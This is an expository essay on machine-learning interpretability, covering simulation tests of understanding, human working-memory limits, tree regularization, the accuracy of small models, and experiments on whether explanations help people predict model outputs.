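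It remains unclear whether a forward simulation test measures the kind of understanding that people need. The clerk who applied the loan model with letters in place of names could do the same with the pneumonia rule. Told that b lowers the risk, the clerk would correctly predict a lower risk for a patient with b than for an otherwise identical patient without it, but would never object to the rule, because nothing about b is surprising. The doctors saw the problem in one rule, though they might have predicted the rest of the model badly. They did need to know which way the rule moved the output, so noticing a flaw takes some ability to predict the model. It also takes knowledge of the world, which the test does not measure.

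One open problem Doshi-Velez and Kim list is what a simplified task must have in common with the real one. They imagine a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method of explanation. Each cell would record how well people did the task with that method. Researchers could use the table to find which tasks are alike and to predict which method would help with a new one, but filling in each cell would take an experiment in a real application.

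Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest some factors that may make tasks alike, including whether the user needs to know general patterns or the reasons for one decision, which part of the problem is incomplete and how badly, and what the user already knows. Time matters too, since a doctor at a bedside must understand an explanation quickly, while someone investigating discrimination may have hours. The first version of their paper, *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (2017), also advises researchers to match their claims to their evaluations. If people can simulate a lending model accurately, researchers may claim that people understand it, but they would have to study lending decisions to claim that it leads to fairer lending.

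### Could testing replace the reader?

Once someone has identified a concern, a computer can often test for it by running the model. To look for the asthma pattern in a neural network, researchers could switch the asthma entry in each patient's record and compare the two outputs. Kim and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that measuring a system's performance does not require anyone to understand it, and that monitoring can detect small disparities across many loan decisions that human readers may miss. But someone generally has to decide in advance what to measure. Tests by race, sex and age will not reveal that a system serves some other group badly. People who inspect the system may find flaws they were not looking for.

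A program could partly overcome this by switching each feature in turn and listing the effects. One line of the list would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk. A person would still have to read that line and object to it, but they would not need to see the model.

How well this works depends on the model's form. In a simple weighted sum, one line completely describes the effect of asthma, but in a neural network the effect may depend on the patient's other features. The list would then need to cover combinations, and 46 features form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three. Caruana and colleagues' newer model needs a much shorter list because it includes only ten of the pairs and no larger groups. Someone who has looked at all 56 of its graphs and heat maps has seen everything that affects its output, but no list of this length could guarantee that for a neural network.

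Human readers also overlook things. Kim and Doshi-Velez give the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues showed that many saliency methods produce similar maps for a trained network and for one that makes random predictions. Kim and Doshi-Velez think people had missed this partly because the maps showed what they expected. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that clinicians seem less able to spot major errors when they use models that highlight explainability. Even in the pneumonia project, where the researchers insisted on readable models, nobody noticed the patterns for lung disease and chest pain until the newer model displayed them two decades later.

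This weakens the case for a human reader but does not refute it, because the argument only requires readers to notice some problems that the tests miss. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that interpretability provides clarity but no guarantee. It gives people reasons to trust or distrust a model, but they can still judge wrongly. Experiments are needed to measure how often readers catch errors.

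Others argue that if people have validated a system well enough, nobody needs to understand it. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls this the "Validation View". The ethicist Alex John London (2019) defended a version of it in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. According to *"Just" accuracy?*, London argues that physicians often cannot explain why a treatment works, and that empirical evidence of a system's accuracy matters most.

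*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds that the arguments so far do not show that explainability is necessary when a human remains involved in the decision. It gives the example of lithium, which doctors prescribe without knowing its mechanism. However, it accepts that fair procedure rules out opaque systems that decide on their own.

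Doshi-Velez and Kim agree with part of this, since they exempt systems that people have validated thoroughly in real use. The disagreement is about how much and what kind of validation is enough. The pneumonia networks did very well on past records. A clinical trial in which their predictions determined who went home would have measured the real outcome and could have exposed the asthma problem, but only by endangering asthma patients. Reading the rules exposed it without that risk. A trial might also miss harm to a small group, such as pregnant women, if few of them took part.

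*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* also rejects the comparison with drugs. It argues that complex medical tools are more like radiography machines, which only specialists may operate, because users need some knowledge of how the tools work to control the ways they can fail. This supports teaching clinicians how a model can go wrong, though learning that may require much less than being able to simulate the model.

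Some critics add that people accept human decisions without seeing how the brain produces them. Lipton replied that people can still explain their actions using what they know about the world, and that almost everyone who doubts this still asks others for explanations. Although the pneumonia doctors could not have described how their own brains worked, they could explain why asthma patients survived, which none of the models could do.

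*Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving from Mythos to Diagnostics* (Valerie Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports the philosopher Maya Krishnan's view, from *Against Interpretability*, that interpretability is unclear as a unifying concept and of questionable usefulness. She wants researchers to concentrate on their end goals, for which interpretability is only one possible solution. Chen and colleagues respond by comparing explanation methods to medical instruments. An X-ray can reveal a fracture and a heart-rate monitor an irregular rhythm, but neither gives a doctor a general understanding of a person's health. They recommend that researchers and users agree on a specific use, choose a method and then test whether it works. One such use is finding out whether a program that detects one kind of object in images relies on the presence of another.

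A use specific enough to test can still leave something unexpected for a reader to notice, because the experimenter can know something that the participants do not. For example, an experimenter could train a model to detect bicycles on photographs in which every bicycle has a rider, then show participants an explanation of the model without telling them what to suspect. The experimenter would know which flaw to look for in their answers, but the participants would be as unaware of it as the pneumonia researchers were of the asthma rule before they read it.

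## How large a model can a person simulate?

The pneumonia doctors had to judge only one rule. Simulating a whole model means keeping track of several things at once, and people can keep track of very few. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, though he meant this as a rough estimate. Nelson Cowan reviewed many later experiments in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) and concluded that people can hold three to five items, about four on average, when they cannot rehearse or group them. The number also varies with the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports that people can recall about eight digits or six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes. Psychologists still debate how to define and measure the limit, according to *Modelling Working Memory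 Capacity*.

To simulate a model, people also have to work out how its parts combine. Graeme Halford and colleagues tested this ability in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) by showing people graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on the values of the others, so they couldn't consider the variables one at a time. People became slower and less accurate when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than guessing.

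The loan model uses four facts, but a person could also simulate a version with ten. Because the score is a sum, the person can take one fact at a time and remember only the running total. If the effect of each fact depended on all the others, the person couldn't keep a running total. Whether a person can simulate a model therefore depends on its form as well as its size, just as form mattered for a computer answering the regulator's question.

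People can stretch the limit by grouping items into chunks. Someone who reads the letters CIAFBINSA as CIA, FBI and NSA has to remember three items instead of nine. *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory* describes two people with average memories who learned through practice to reproduce strings of 80 to 90 digits, partly by turning the digits into historical dates or concrete nouns. But the skill does not carry over to other material. Live Science's *Mind's Limit Found* mentions a man who could repeat 80 digits but remembered only about seven words, like everyone else.

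A chunk can make the loan model shorter too. Suppose the lender calls applicants "steady" if they have two years in the job and no missed payments. Then an applicant without a past default must either have a high enough income or be steady, and an applicant with a default must meet both conditions. This version gives the same output as the weighted sum for all 16 combinations, and the reader has to keep three things in mind instead of four. But the reader also has to learn what "steady" means and check it for each applicant.

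### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested whether defined concepts of this kind make a model easier or harder to simulate. They wrote decision sets by hand to control exactly how complex the if-then rules were. They told participants that a machine learning system had studied a group of aliens and learned either what each alien liked to eat or which medicines would treat its symptoms. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens' tastes or illnesses, so they had to rely on the rules.

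The experiments varied three kinds of complexity:

- **Size.** The decision set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line listed 2 or 5 possible outputs.
- **New concepts.** The rules used 1, 3 or 5 concepts, each combining several conditions. The researchers either gave each concept a name and a separate definition, or wrote its conditions out in full inside the rules.
- **Repeated terms.** The facts about the alien appeared in the rules 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

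Each participant did three tasks. In simulation, they saw some facts about an alien and chose an output that fitted the rules. In verification, they saw a recommended food or medicine and said whether it agreed with the rules. In the counterfactual task, they saw one fact replaced and said whether this would change a recommendation from right to wrong or the reverse.

The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments, one for each combination of a kind of complexity and a subject (food or medicine). They analysed the answers of only 367 of these 900 people, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. The table gives the estimated effects on response time, with the range across experiments where it matters.

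| Change | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more concept | about 6 seconds |
| One more line | about 1 second |
| One more output in each line | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more repetition of the facts | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds |
| Naming concepts instead of writing them out | 8 to 13 seconds |
| Verification instead of simulation | 4 to 16 seconds |
| Counterfactual task instead of simulation | 9 to 21 seconds |

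New concepts added the most time. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added only eight or nine. The number of concepts had a statistically significant effect in both the food and medicine domains, size in only one, and repetition in neither.

Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to save time, but people were faster when the conditions were written out, even though this made the lines longer. They suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones. Unfamiliarity may also have slowed participants, who saw each concept briefly before moving on to another alien and so had little chance to learn it as a single unit. A loan officer who has used the word "steady" for years might work faster with it than with the conditions written out.

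None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. But the odds of a correct answer were about 30% to 80% lower for the counterfactual task than for simulation, depending on the experiment, even though the counterfactual task had only two possible answers. It was the hardest task, perhaps because people had to apply the rules both before and after the change.

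These experiments show how quickly the effort grows, but not how large a decision set people can handle. The largest set had ten lines, and participants could look at the rules throughout. The analysis also included only people who had shown they could work with such rules, which most of those who signed up had not. Results from other studies on model size are mixed. In an experiment with models of housing prices, longer models were harder to simulate, but Lage and colleagues cite several studies in which people sometimes found larger models more interpretable.

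### How many steps people can get right

A study by Slack, Friedler and colleagues comes closer to finding a limit. People filled in worksheets for small neural networks, and the researchers also tested decision trees and logistic regression. They counted the operations a computer performs to run each model on a given input, to see whether this count could predict how well people would do, whatever the type of model.

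Each question in a decision tree takes three operations: looking up a value, comparing it with a threshold, and checking whether the tree has reached an end point. A path with 5 questions takes 17 operations in total, and a path with 10 takes 32. At this rate, a path with 20 questions would take 62.

| Model | Correct on original input | Correct on altered input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
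| Decision trees | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural networks | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time on each input and 25% of the time on both. Participants did clearly better with trees than with logistic regression or networks. They did clearly better with logistic regression than with networks only on the altered input and on both inputs together. They spent much less time on the altered input than on the original, which suggests that they did not redo the whole calculation.

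These error rates are high for such small models. The models had two to five inputs, and the networks had one intermediate layer of three units. The researchers had planned to include models with ten inputs but dropped them when a pilot study took too long. Even so, some people spent more than half an hour on one network.

A person is more likely to make a mistake in a longer calculation. If they get each step right 99% of the time, the chance of completing 17 steps without a mistake is 84%. For 100 steps it is only 37%. Some mistakes leave the output unchanged, so people would give the right answer more often than these figures imply. Slack and colleagues found that participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and suggested that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations.

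That figure is tentative, because the study included no trees or logistic regressions of that size. People may have failed because of the number of steps or because of something else about neural networks. Accuracy on trees clearly fell as the number of operations rose, but accuracy on the other two types of model did not.

The number of steps also depends on how a person does the calculation. For logistic regression, the worksheet asked participants to compute a weighted sum, convert it into a probability with an exponential formula, and answer "yes" if the probability was at least one half. But the probability is at least one half exactly when the sum is zero or more. Someone who knows this can skip the formula and get the same answer.

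### Training a model to stay small

If developers want a model that people can simulate, they can include its size in the training objective. With regularization, training minimises not just the error on past examples but

error + λ × complexity

where λ is a number that the developers choose. A larger λ makes training accept more error in return for a simpler model. For a decision set, the complexity might be the number of rules. For a weighted sum, a common choice is the total size of the weights, ignoring their signs, which is known as an L1 penalty. It tends to push many weights to exactly zero. If a lender starts with 40 facts and 34 of the weights become zero, a person only has to add up the remaining six.

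Lage and colleagues' results can help developers decide what to penalise. Researchers have often tried to reduce the overlap between rules, which means fewer terms repeat. Since repetition slowed people down only a little, developers might do better to limit the number of lines and be careful about adding new concepts.

An L1 penalty does less for a neural network, because even a network with many zero weights can combine its inputs in complicated ways. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, proposed a penalty based directly on how many steps a person would need. Doshi-Velez was one of the authors, and they took their aim from Lipton's definition of simulatability. Their method, tree regularization, trains a network so that a small decision tree can imitate it. It works as follows:

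1. Run the network with its current weights on a set of training inputs, and record its yes-or-no outputs.
2. Fit a decision tree to these outputs instead of to the correct answers, and prune unnecessary branches.
3. Count the questions that the tree asks for each input, and take the average. This is the average path length.
4. Multiply the average path length by λ and add it to the network's error.
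5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the total, and repeat.

The researchers penalised the average path length because it measures how many steps a person takes for a typical input. Penalising the total number of questions in the tree would also penalise long branches that only a few unusual inputs reach.

The last step is hard to combine with gradient descent, which trains a neural network by changing each weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the total. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the fitted tree unchanged and occasionally changes it abruptly, so the path length has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The researchers therefore trained a second, much smaller network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. Its estimates change smoothly, so gradient descent can follow them. They trained it on 50 to 100 examples of weights with their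 measured path lengths, and kept retraining it as the first network changed.

They tried the method on speech recordings and on the records of patients with HIV or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The sepsis data covered 11,786 intensive-care patients, with 35 measurements every hour. When the trees' average path length was 2 to 10 questions, the tree-regularized networks had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks with ordinary penalties and equally simple trees.

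A sepsis specialist who read the trees said they helped him understand what the networks might be doing. The tree for predicting who would need a ventilator used four measures of breathing, which he considered sensible. The tree for predicting deaths was stranger, giving a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some with it. As with the asthma rule, this led to ideas about factors missing from the data. This is only one expert's reaction, and the study did not test whether clinicians could simulate the trees or make better decisions with them.

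In most cases, the network and its tree gave the same output for about 85 to 90% of test examples. Agreement ranged from 81% for deaths in hospital to 93% for several other outcomes. Someone who steps through the tree perfectly will still get the network's output wrong for perhaps one patient in eight. A computer can run both and find the patients for whom their outputs differ, but the reader has no explanation of what the network did for those patients.

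The missing cases matter especially if the network is more accurate than its tree. When the two give the same yes-or-no answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the network's advantage must come entirely from the cases where they differ, which the tree cannot explain.

High agreement can also be less impressive than it looks. If a network predicts death for 10% of patients, a tree that predicts survival for everybody agrees with it 90% of the time. Even when the two give the same output for a patient, their reasons may differ.

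### What a small model costs in accuracy

A hospital could avoid these problems by using a small tree instead of the network, but Wu and colleagues found that trees trained directly on the data were noticeably less accurate than their networks. Such results fit a long-standing belief that people have to choose between simple models and accurate ones, a conflict the statistician Leo Breiman called the Occam dilemma in 2001.

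Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that very small models do about as well as complicated ones on most problems with tabular data and noisy outcomes. Tabular data are arranged in rows and columns, such as a table of loan applications. Outcomes are noisy if cases with the same recorded facts can turn out differently, as when one of two seemingly identical borrowers repays and the other does not.

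Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, came to this view through work on New York City's power grid that began in 2007. Her team tried to predict fires and explosions in manholes from repair tickets and from records of underground cables that went back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could understand the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and define the problem better, which made the predictions more accurate.

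Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict partly because he considered only very simple models. A linear model has to raise or lower the risk by the same amount for every year of age, while an additive model can let the risk fall and then level off. Breiman's method for building decision trees, CART, chooses one question at a time and never searches for the best overall tree. When CART produces a poor tree, a better one of the same size may exist, and newer methods can often find it within minutes. The trees in Wu and colleagues' comparison may have had the same weakness, because standard software also chooses questions one at a time.

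She uses another of Breiman's ideas, the Rashomon effect, to explain why good small models exist. The effect is that many different models often predict the same data about equally well. Researchers call the collection of these models the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

The more random the outcomes are, the less accuracy a model gains from extra detail. In the loan example, the loan officer's rule of thumb, which approves people with a high enough income and no default, disagrees with the model on two of the 16 combinations of facts. Suppose that 4% of applicants have one of these two combinations. If all of them would repay, the model is right about all of them and the rule of thumb about none, so the rule is four percentage points less accurate overall. If only 55% of them would repay, the model is right about 55% of them and the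 rule about 45%, so the rule is only 0.4 percentage points less accurate overall.

Rudin and her colleagues make a more general argument. A large Rashomon set may contain a given complex model and everything sufficiently similar to it. If one of those models is simple, the set includes a simple model that performs well. Noise makes this more likely in another way. Complex models trained on noisy data tend to do worse on new data, so developers have to move to simpler types of model, and many models of those types perform about equally well.

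The argument holds only if there is enough noise and simple models can come close to complex ones. Developers can't assume either for a new problem, so they still have to train both kinds of model and compare them. Rudin is a leading advocate of small models, and much of the work she cites is her own.

As Breiman pointed out, the Rashomon effect makes it harder to interpret what a small model shows, because two statisticians may find equally accurate models of the same data and draw different conclusions about the world. For example, if the pneumonia records had included prescriptions for inhalers, an equally accurate model might have used those instead of asthma, and the doctors would have read a different rule. For some datasets, a computer can now list every small decision tree that is nearly as accurate as the best one, so people can check whether a pattern appears in all of them.

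Recent comparisons support Rudin only in part. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly with few examples. However, single decision trees become large and cumbersome with many features. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) reports that tree ensembles are consistently the strongest general-purpose method in benchmarks. An ensemble may combine hundreds of trees, too many for a person to step through in reasonable time.

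*XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. The network beat other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. It roughly matched XGBoost, a popular ensemble method, on some datasets and did slightly worse on others. This suggests that the older interpretable models did lose some accuracy, though the comparison comes from researchers promoting a new method. The network is not obviously human-simulatable, since a person would have to calculate its internal features before using them.

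Neural networks have improved on tabular data. TabPFN, a transformer pretrained for use on new tables, now achieves the best accuracy on small and medium-sized datasets, including those where additive models seemed most competitive, according to the same 2026 paper on tabular regression. Rudin had written in 2025 that neural networks had not made, and could not make, much progress on many noisy problems. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) calls the model's processing opaque, although its experiments found some interpretable structure. TabPFN could rank first by a very small margin, so its success does not refute Rudin's claim that small models do about as well.

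*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Methods that explicitly looked for models with few parts took significantly longer to train. For predicting numbers, two of the most accurate methods were symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and explainable boosting machines, which add up separate contributions, as Caruana and colleagues' newer pneumonia model does.

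Models that researchers call interpretable can still be too large to hold in mind. To simulate the pneumonia model, a person would have to read 56 values from graphs and heat maps and add them up. A patient person could do this, but 56 values are far more than the four chunks people can hold in mind at once. Evidence that interpretable models are accurate therefore doesn't always show that human-simulatable models are accurate. Rudin makes the stronger claim that many problems need only a model that fits on an index card, or even a simple scorecard.

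She does not make this claim for images or language, where very complex neural networks dominate. One reason she gives is that these problems have little noise. Whether a photograph contains a chair doesn't vary by chance, so a more detailed model can keep gaining accuracy. This explanation fits language less well, because many different words can follow the same beginning of a sentence.

Perhaps more importantly, simple models cannot perform nearly as well as complex ones on these tasks. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. A chair can appear anywhere in it, at any angle and in any light, so the brightness of one pixel is almost no help in detecting a chair. A small tree can test only a few pixels. Even if a larger tree worked, people would learn little from a test such as whether pixel 40,012 is brighter than pixel 9,300. Wu and colleagues left such inputs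 to future work.

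## Do explanations help people predict models too large to work through?

Nobody can step through a neural network that classifies photographs or sentences, but people can still try to predict its outputs. Researchers have developed many post-hoc explanations that might help. Testing whether they do is hard, because people can often predict a model's outputs without knowing anything about the model.

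Suppose a network labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 81% of them right. Someone who has never seen the network but labels every review correctly will agree with it 81% of the time. If this person had also read explanations of the network, the explanations would seem to have worked very well.

Researchers therefore need to measure how well people predict the model without explanations, and count only the improvement with them. They also need to include many cases that the model gets wrong. If the model is wrong on half the test cases, someone who always gives the correct label will agree with it only half the time, which is no better than guessing. To do better, they have to learn something about the model. But the model is wrong far more often than usual on such a test, so the results don't show how often people would predict it correctly in everyday use.

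Even a study with a baseline can be hard to interpret if the model is usually right. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified beer reviews and news articles themselves, then used an explanation to predict a model's output. The models classified about 80% to 90% of the texts correctly. A participant who also classified them well would therefore have little room to improve, and an explanation could raise a weaker participant's score just by pointing to the correct label.

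The explanations must not reveal the answers either. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) describe an extreme case in which the explanation encodes only the model's output. Readers would get a perfect score without learning how the model works.

### Five methods on two kinds of data

Hase and Bansal were, by their own account, the first to combine all these safeguards. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions in person. One network labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation:

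- LIME runs the model on many altered versions of an input and fits a small weighted sum to the outputs.
- Anchor looks for a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model almost always gives the same output.
- The prototype method uses a network that classifies inputs by their similarity to stored examples, and shows the most similar example.
- The decision boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips.
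- The composite method combines the other four.

In the forward simulation test, participants studied 16 inputs with the correct answers and the model's outputs, then predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's output for an altered version of an input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. About half the alterations changed the output.

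The table shows how many percentage points participants gained from each method, with 95% margins of error. It groups the same predictions in two ways, by type of data and by type of test.

| Method | Income data | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
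| Prototype | 1.7 ± 10.1 | 3.7 ± 9.7 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 0.3 ± 10.3 | 3.8 ± 11.1 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Without explanations, participants were right about 71% of the time on the income data and 63% on the film reviews. Only two results are statistically significant. LIME helped on the income data, and prototypes helped in the counterfactual test. Even these are uncertain, since the gain from LIME could be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. With 20 estimates and a 5% threshold, one significant result would probably appear by chance even if no method helped. But the margins of error are so wide that several of the other methods may also have helped.

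In one example, the explanations did not show that changing three words would flip the network's rating. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but rated "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events" as negative. After seeing an explanation, participants predicted the new rating correctly only 7 times out of 13. Anchor's rule depended on the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied to the altered version. LIME listed five words, including the three that had changed, but gave them weights too small to suggest that the rating would change.

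Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. These ratings did not predict whether participants would correctly predict the model's output on the altered input. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. The composite explanations were among the highest rated on both kinds of data, yet did not clearly improve predictions on either. A developer who chose an explanation method by asking users which they found most informative could easily choose one that doesn't help them predict the model's output.

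Colin and colleagues criticise experiments in which everyone predicts first without explanations and then with them. People may do better the second time because they have practised. That improvement would make the explanations look more useful than they are, so the criticism casts more doubt on the two significant gains than on the results near zero. Later studies have kept the same order, including *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), in which 29 people predicted an AI agent's next move.

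### Heat maps on photographs

In their own experiments, Colin and colleagues gave each participant only one kind of explanation, or none. The explanations were saliency maps and similar heat maps. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images shown without heat maps. They could look back at the five examples while predicting.

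The researchers used three image tasks. In the first, a network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. In the second, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that people cannot distinguish by the leaf's shape. In the third, a network tried to tell kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused. In the first and third tasks, where participants might know the answer themselves, the model misclassified half the images they saw. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds.

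| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Heat map unrelated to the model | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Saliency | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient × Input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Heat maps clearly helped with the huskies and wolves, where Grad-CAM raised accuracy by about 21 points and SmoothGrad and Occlusion also helped significantly. On the leaves, Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points. None of the methods helped with the foxes. The unrelated heat maps did not significantly help on any task, so the gains did not come just from people paying more attention to a colourful picture.

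Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps fail when people need to know which feature the model uses as well as where it is in the image. If a heat map highlights snow, a participant can guess that the model associates snow with wolves and apply this to the next photograph. If it highlights a fox's ears, which both kinds of fox have, the participant still doesn't know whether their width or their pointed shape matters. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes and found that the more similar they were, the less the heat maps helped. This fits the hypothesis, but there were only three tasks, so something else about the foxes could be responsible.

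A common automatic test of heat maps did not predict which ones would help people. The test removes the highlighted pixels and measures how far the model's score falls. A large drop shows that the heat map has found pixels that matter to the model, but people may still be unable to work out a rule from them.

### Changing an output without predicting it

Researchers can also stop people from relying on their own answers by choosing a task people are bad at. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) used models that distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right about 60% of the time, while a linear model that weighs individual words reached 87.8% and BERT, a neural network for text, reached 89.8%. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) goes further by using a task in which neither expertise nor visual intuition helps, so anyone who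 predicts the model better than chance must have learned something about its rule.

Arora and colleagues gave their 173 participants much more opportunity to learn than Hase and Bansal gave theirs. Participants first guessed the model's output for a review. They then edited the review to lower the model's confidence in its output or flip that output, without changing what the review said about the stay. They saw the effect of each edit within seconds. Each participant worked on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. Some groups saw highlighted words as explanations in the training reviews, but the test reviews had no highlights. Participants made about 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model's response to roughly 225 edited texts.

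None of these explanations made participants significantly better at predicting the models. For BERT, participants guessed correctly 57.1% of the time without explanations, 56.4% with LIME explanations and 56.6% with Integrated Gradients. For the linear model, they guessed correctly 53.1% of the time without explanations and 54.5% with each word's weight shown as a highlight. After allowing for differences between groups of participants, the researchers estimated the gain for the linear model at 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 6.7.

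The result for the linear model fits Lipton's point that linear models can be hard to simulate when they have very many inputs. Participants saw only the weights of words in the reviews they read. They would have had to remember many weights and add them up to predict a new output.

Some explanations did help people change the outputs. The researchers trained a second linear model to imitate BERT, and its output matched BERT's on 88.2% of about 13,700 additional reviews. They showed one group of participants the 20 words this model associated most strongly with each label, and also highlighted influential words in the reviews. During the test, when they could no longer see the words, this group flipped BERT's output on 31.6% of reviews, compared with 12.4% for participants without explanations. But they guessed BERT's original output correctly only 55.7% of the time, slightly less often than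 those without explanations.

A person can therefore learn which words push the output one way without learning how all the words in a review combine. This affects the choice between the two kinds of counterfactual test, because the editing task is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version, in which people look for a change that alters the output. Explanations that seemed useless when people had to predict outputs were quite useful for finding such changes.

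The evidence is weaker for the linear model's own weights. Participants who had seen the weights reduced the model's confidence by 8.9 points during the test, compared with 5.9 points for those who had not. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant in their discussion, but their estimated 95% interval for it runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points, which barely includes zero.

### Explanations in the model's own words

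Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which avoids some of the problems with heat maps and word weights. A sentence can state a general rule that the reader can apply to new questions. But the model may not follow the rule itself. When someone asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, it answered "yes" and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. When asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no".

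Chen and colleagues, who report this example, proposed two measures of such explanations. They first have language models write new questions related to the explanation. They then keep only the questions for which a reader can infer the model's answer from the explanation, and call this set C\*. The measures are:

precision = (number of questions in C\* where the model gives the inferred answer) ÷ (number of questions in C\*)

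generality = 1 − (average similarity between two questions in C\*)

For example, the earlier explanation was that eagles can fly because all birds can. The new questions are whether penguins, sparrows, owls and swans can fly, and whether whales can swim. The explanation doesn't apply to whales, so C\* contains only the four questions about birds. A reader would expect "yes" to all four. If the model answers "no" for penguins and "yes" for the rest, precision is 3/4.

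One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to ignore common words such as "can", then divide the number of words they share by the number of different words across both. "Penguins fly" and "owls fly" share one word out of three. Every other pair here does too, so generality is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. An explanation that mentioned only eagles would support a narrower range of questions, so its generality would usually be lower.

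Readers may disagree about what an explanation implies, so Chen and colleagues told them to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and to use common knowledge for anything it left out. Given the explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks, for example, readers should infer that the model will answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can, even though the model might not have learned that pigs are omnivores. Agreement between readers was still only moderate.

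In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both since superseded, on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Human readers judged what the explanations implied. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. Precision changed little whether the model reasoned before answering or justified its answer afterwards. The researchers had expected reasoning written beforehand to be more precise, because the answer could then depend on it.

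People may also misread how the steps of such reasoning depend on each other, as the title of *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) suggests. The paper identified the real dependencies by removing a sentence from a model's reasoning and having the model regenerate a later one. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and coherent. These ratings barely correlated with precision (0.01), although different people's ratings correlated moderately with each other (0.39). As with Hase and Bansal's ratings, people's approval of an explanation was a poor guide to whether it would help them predict the model. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make its behaviour more predictable.

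However, precision doesn't measure how much an explanation helps. Chen and colleagues had no comparison group without explanations, and someone who knows that owls can fly might predict the model's answer without one. Precision also leaves out questions the explanation doesn't address, although users may care about those too.

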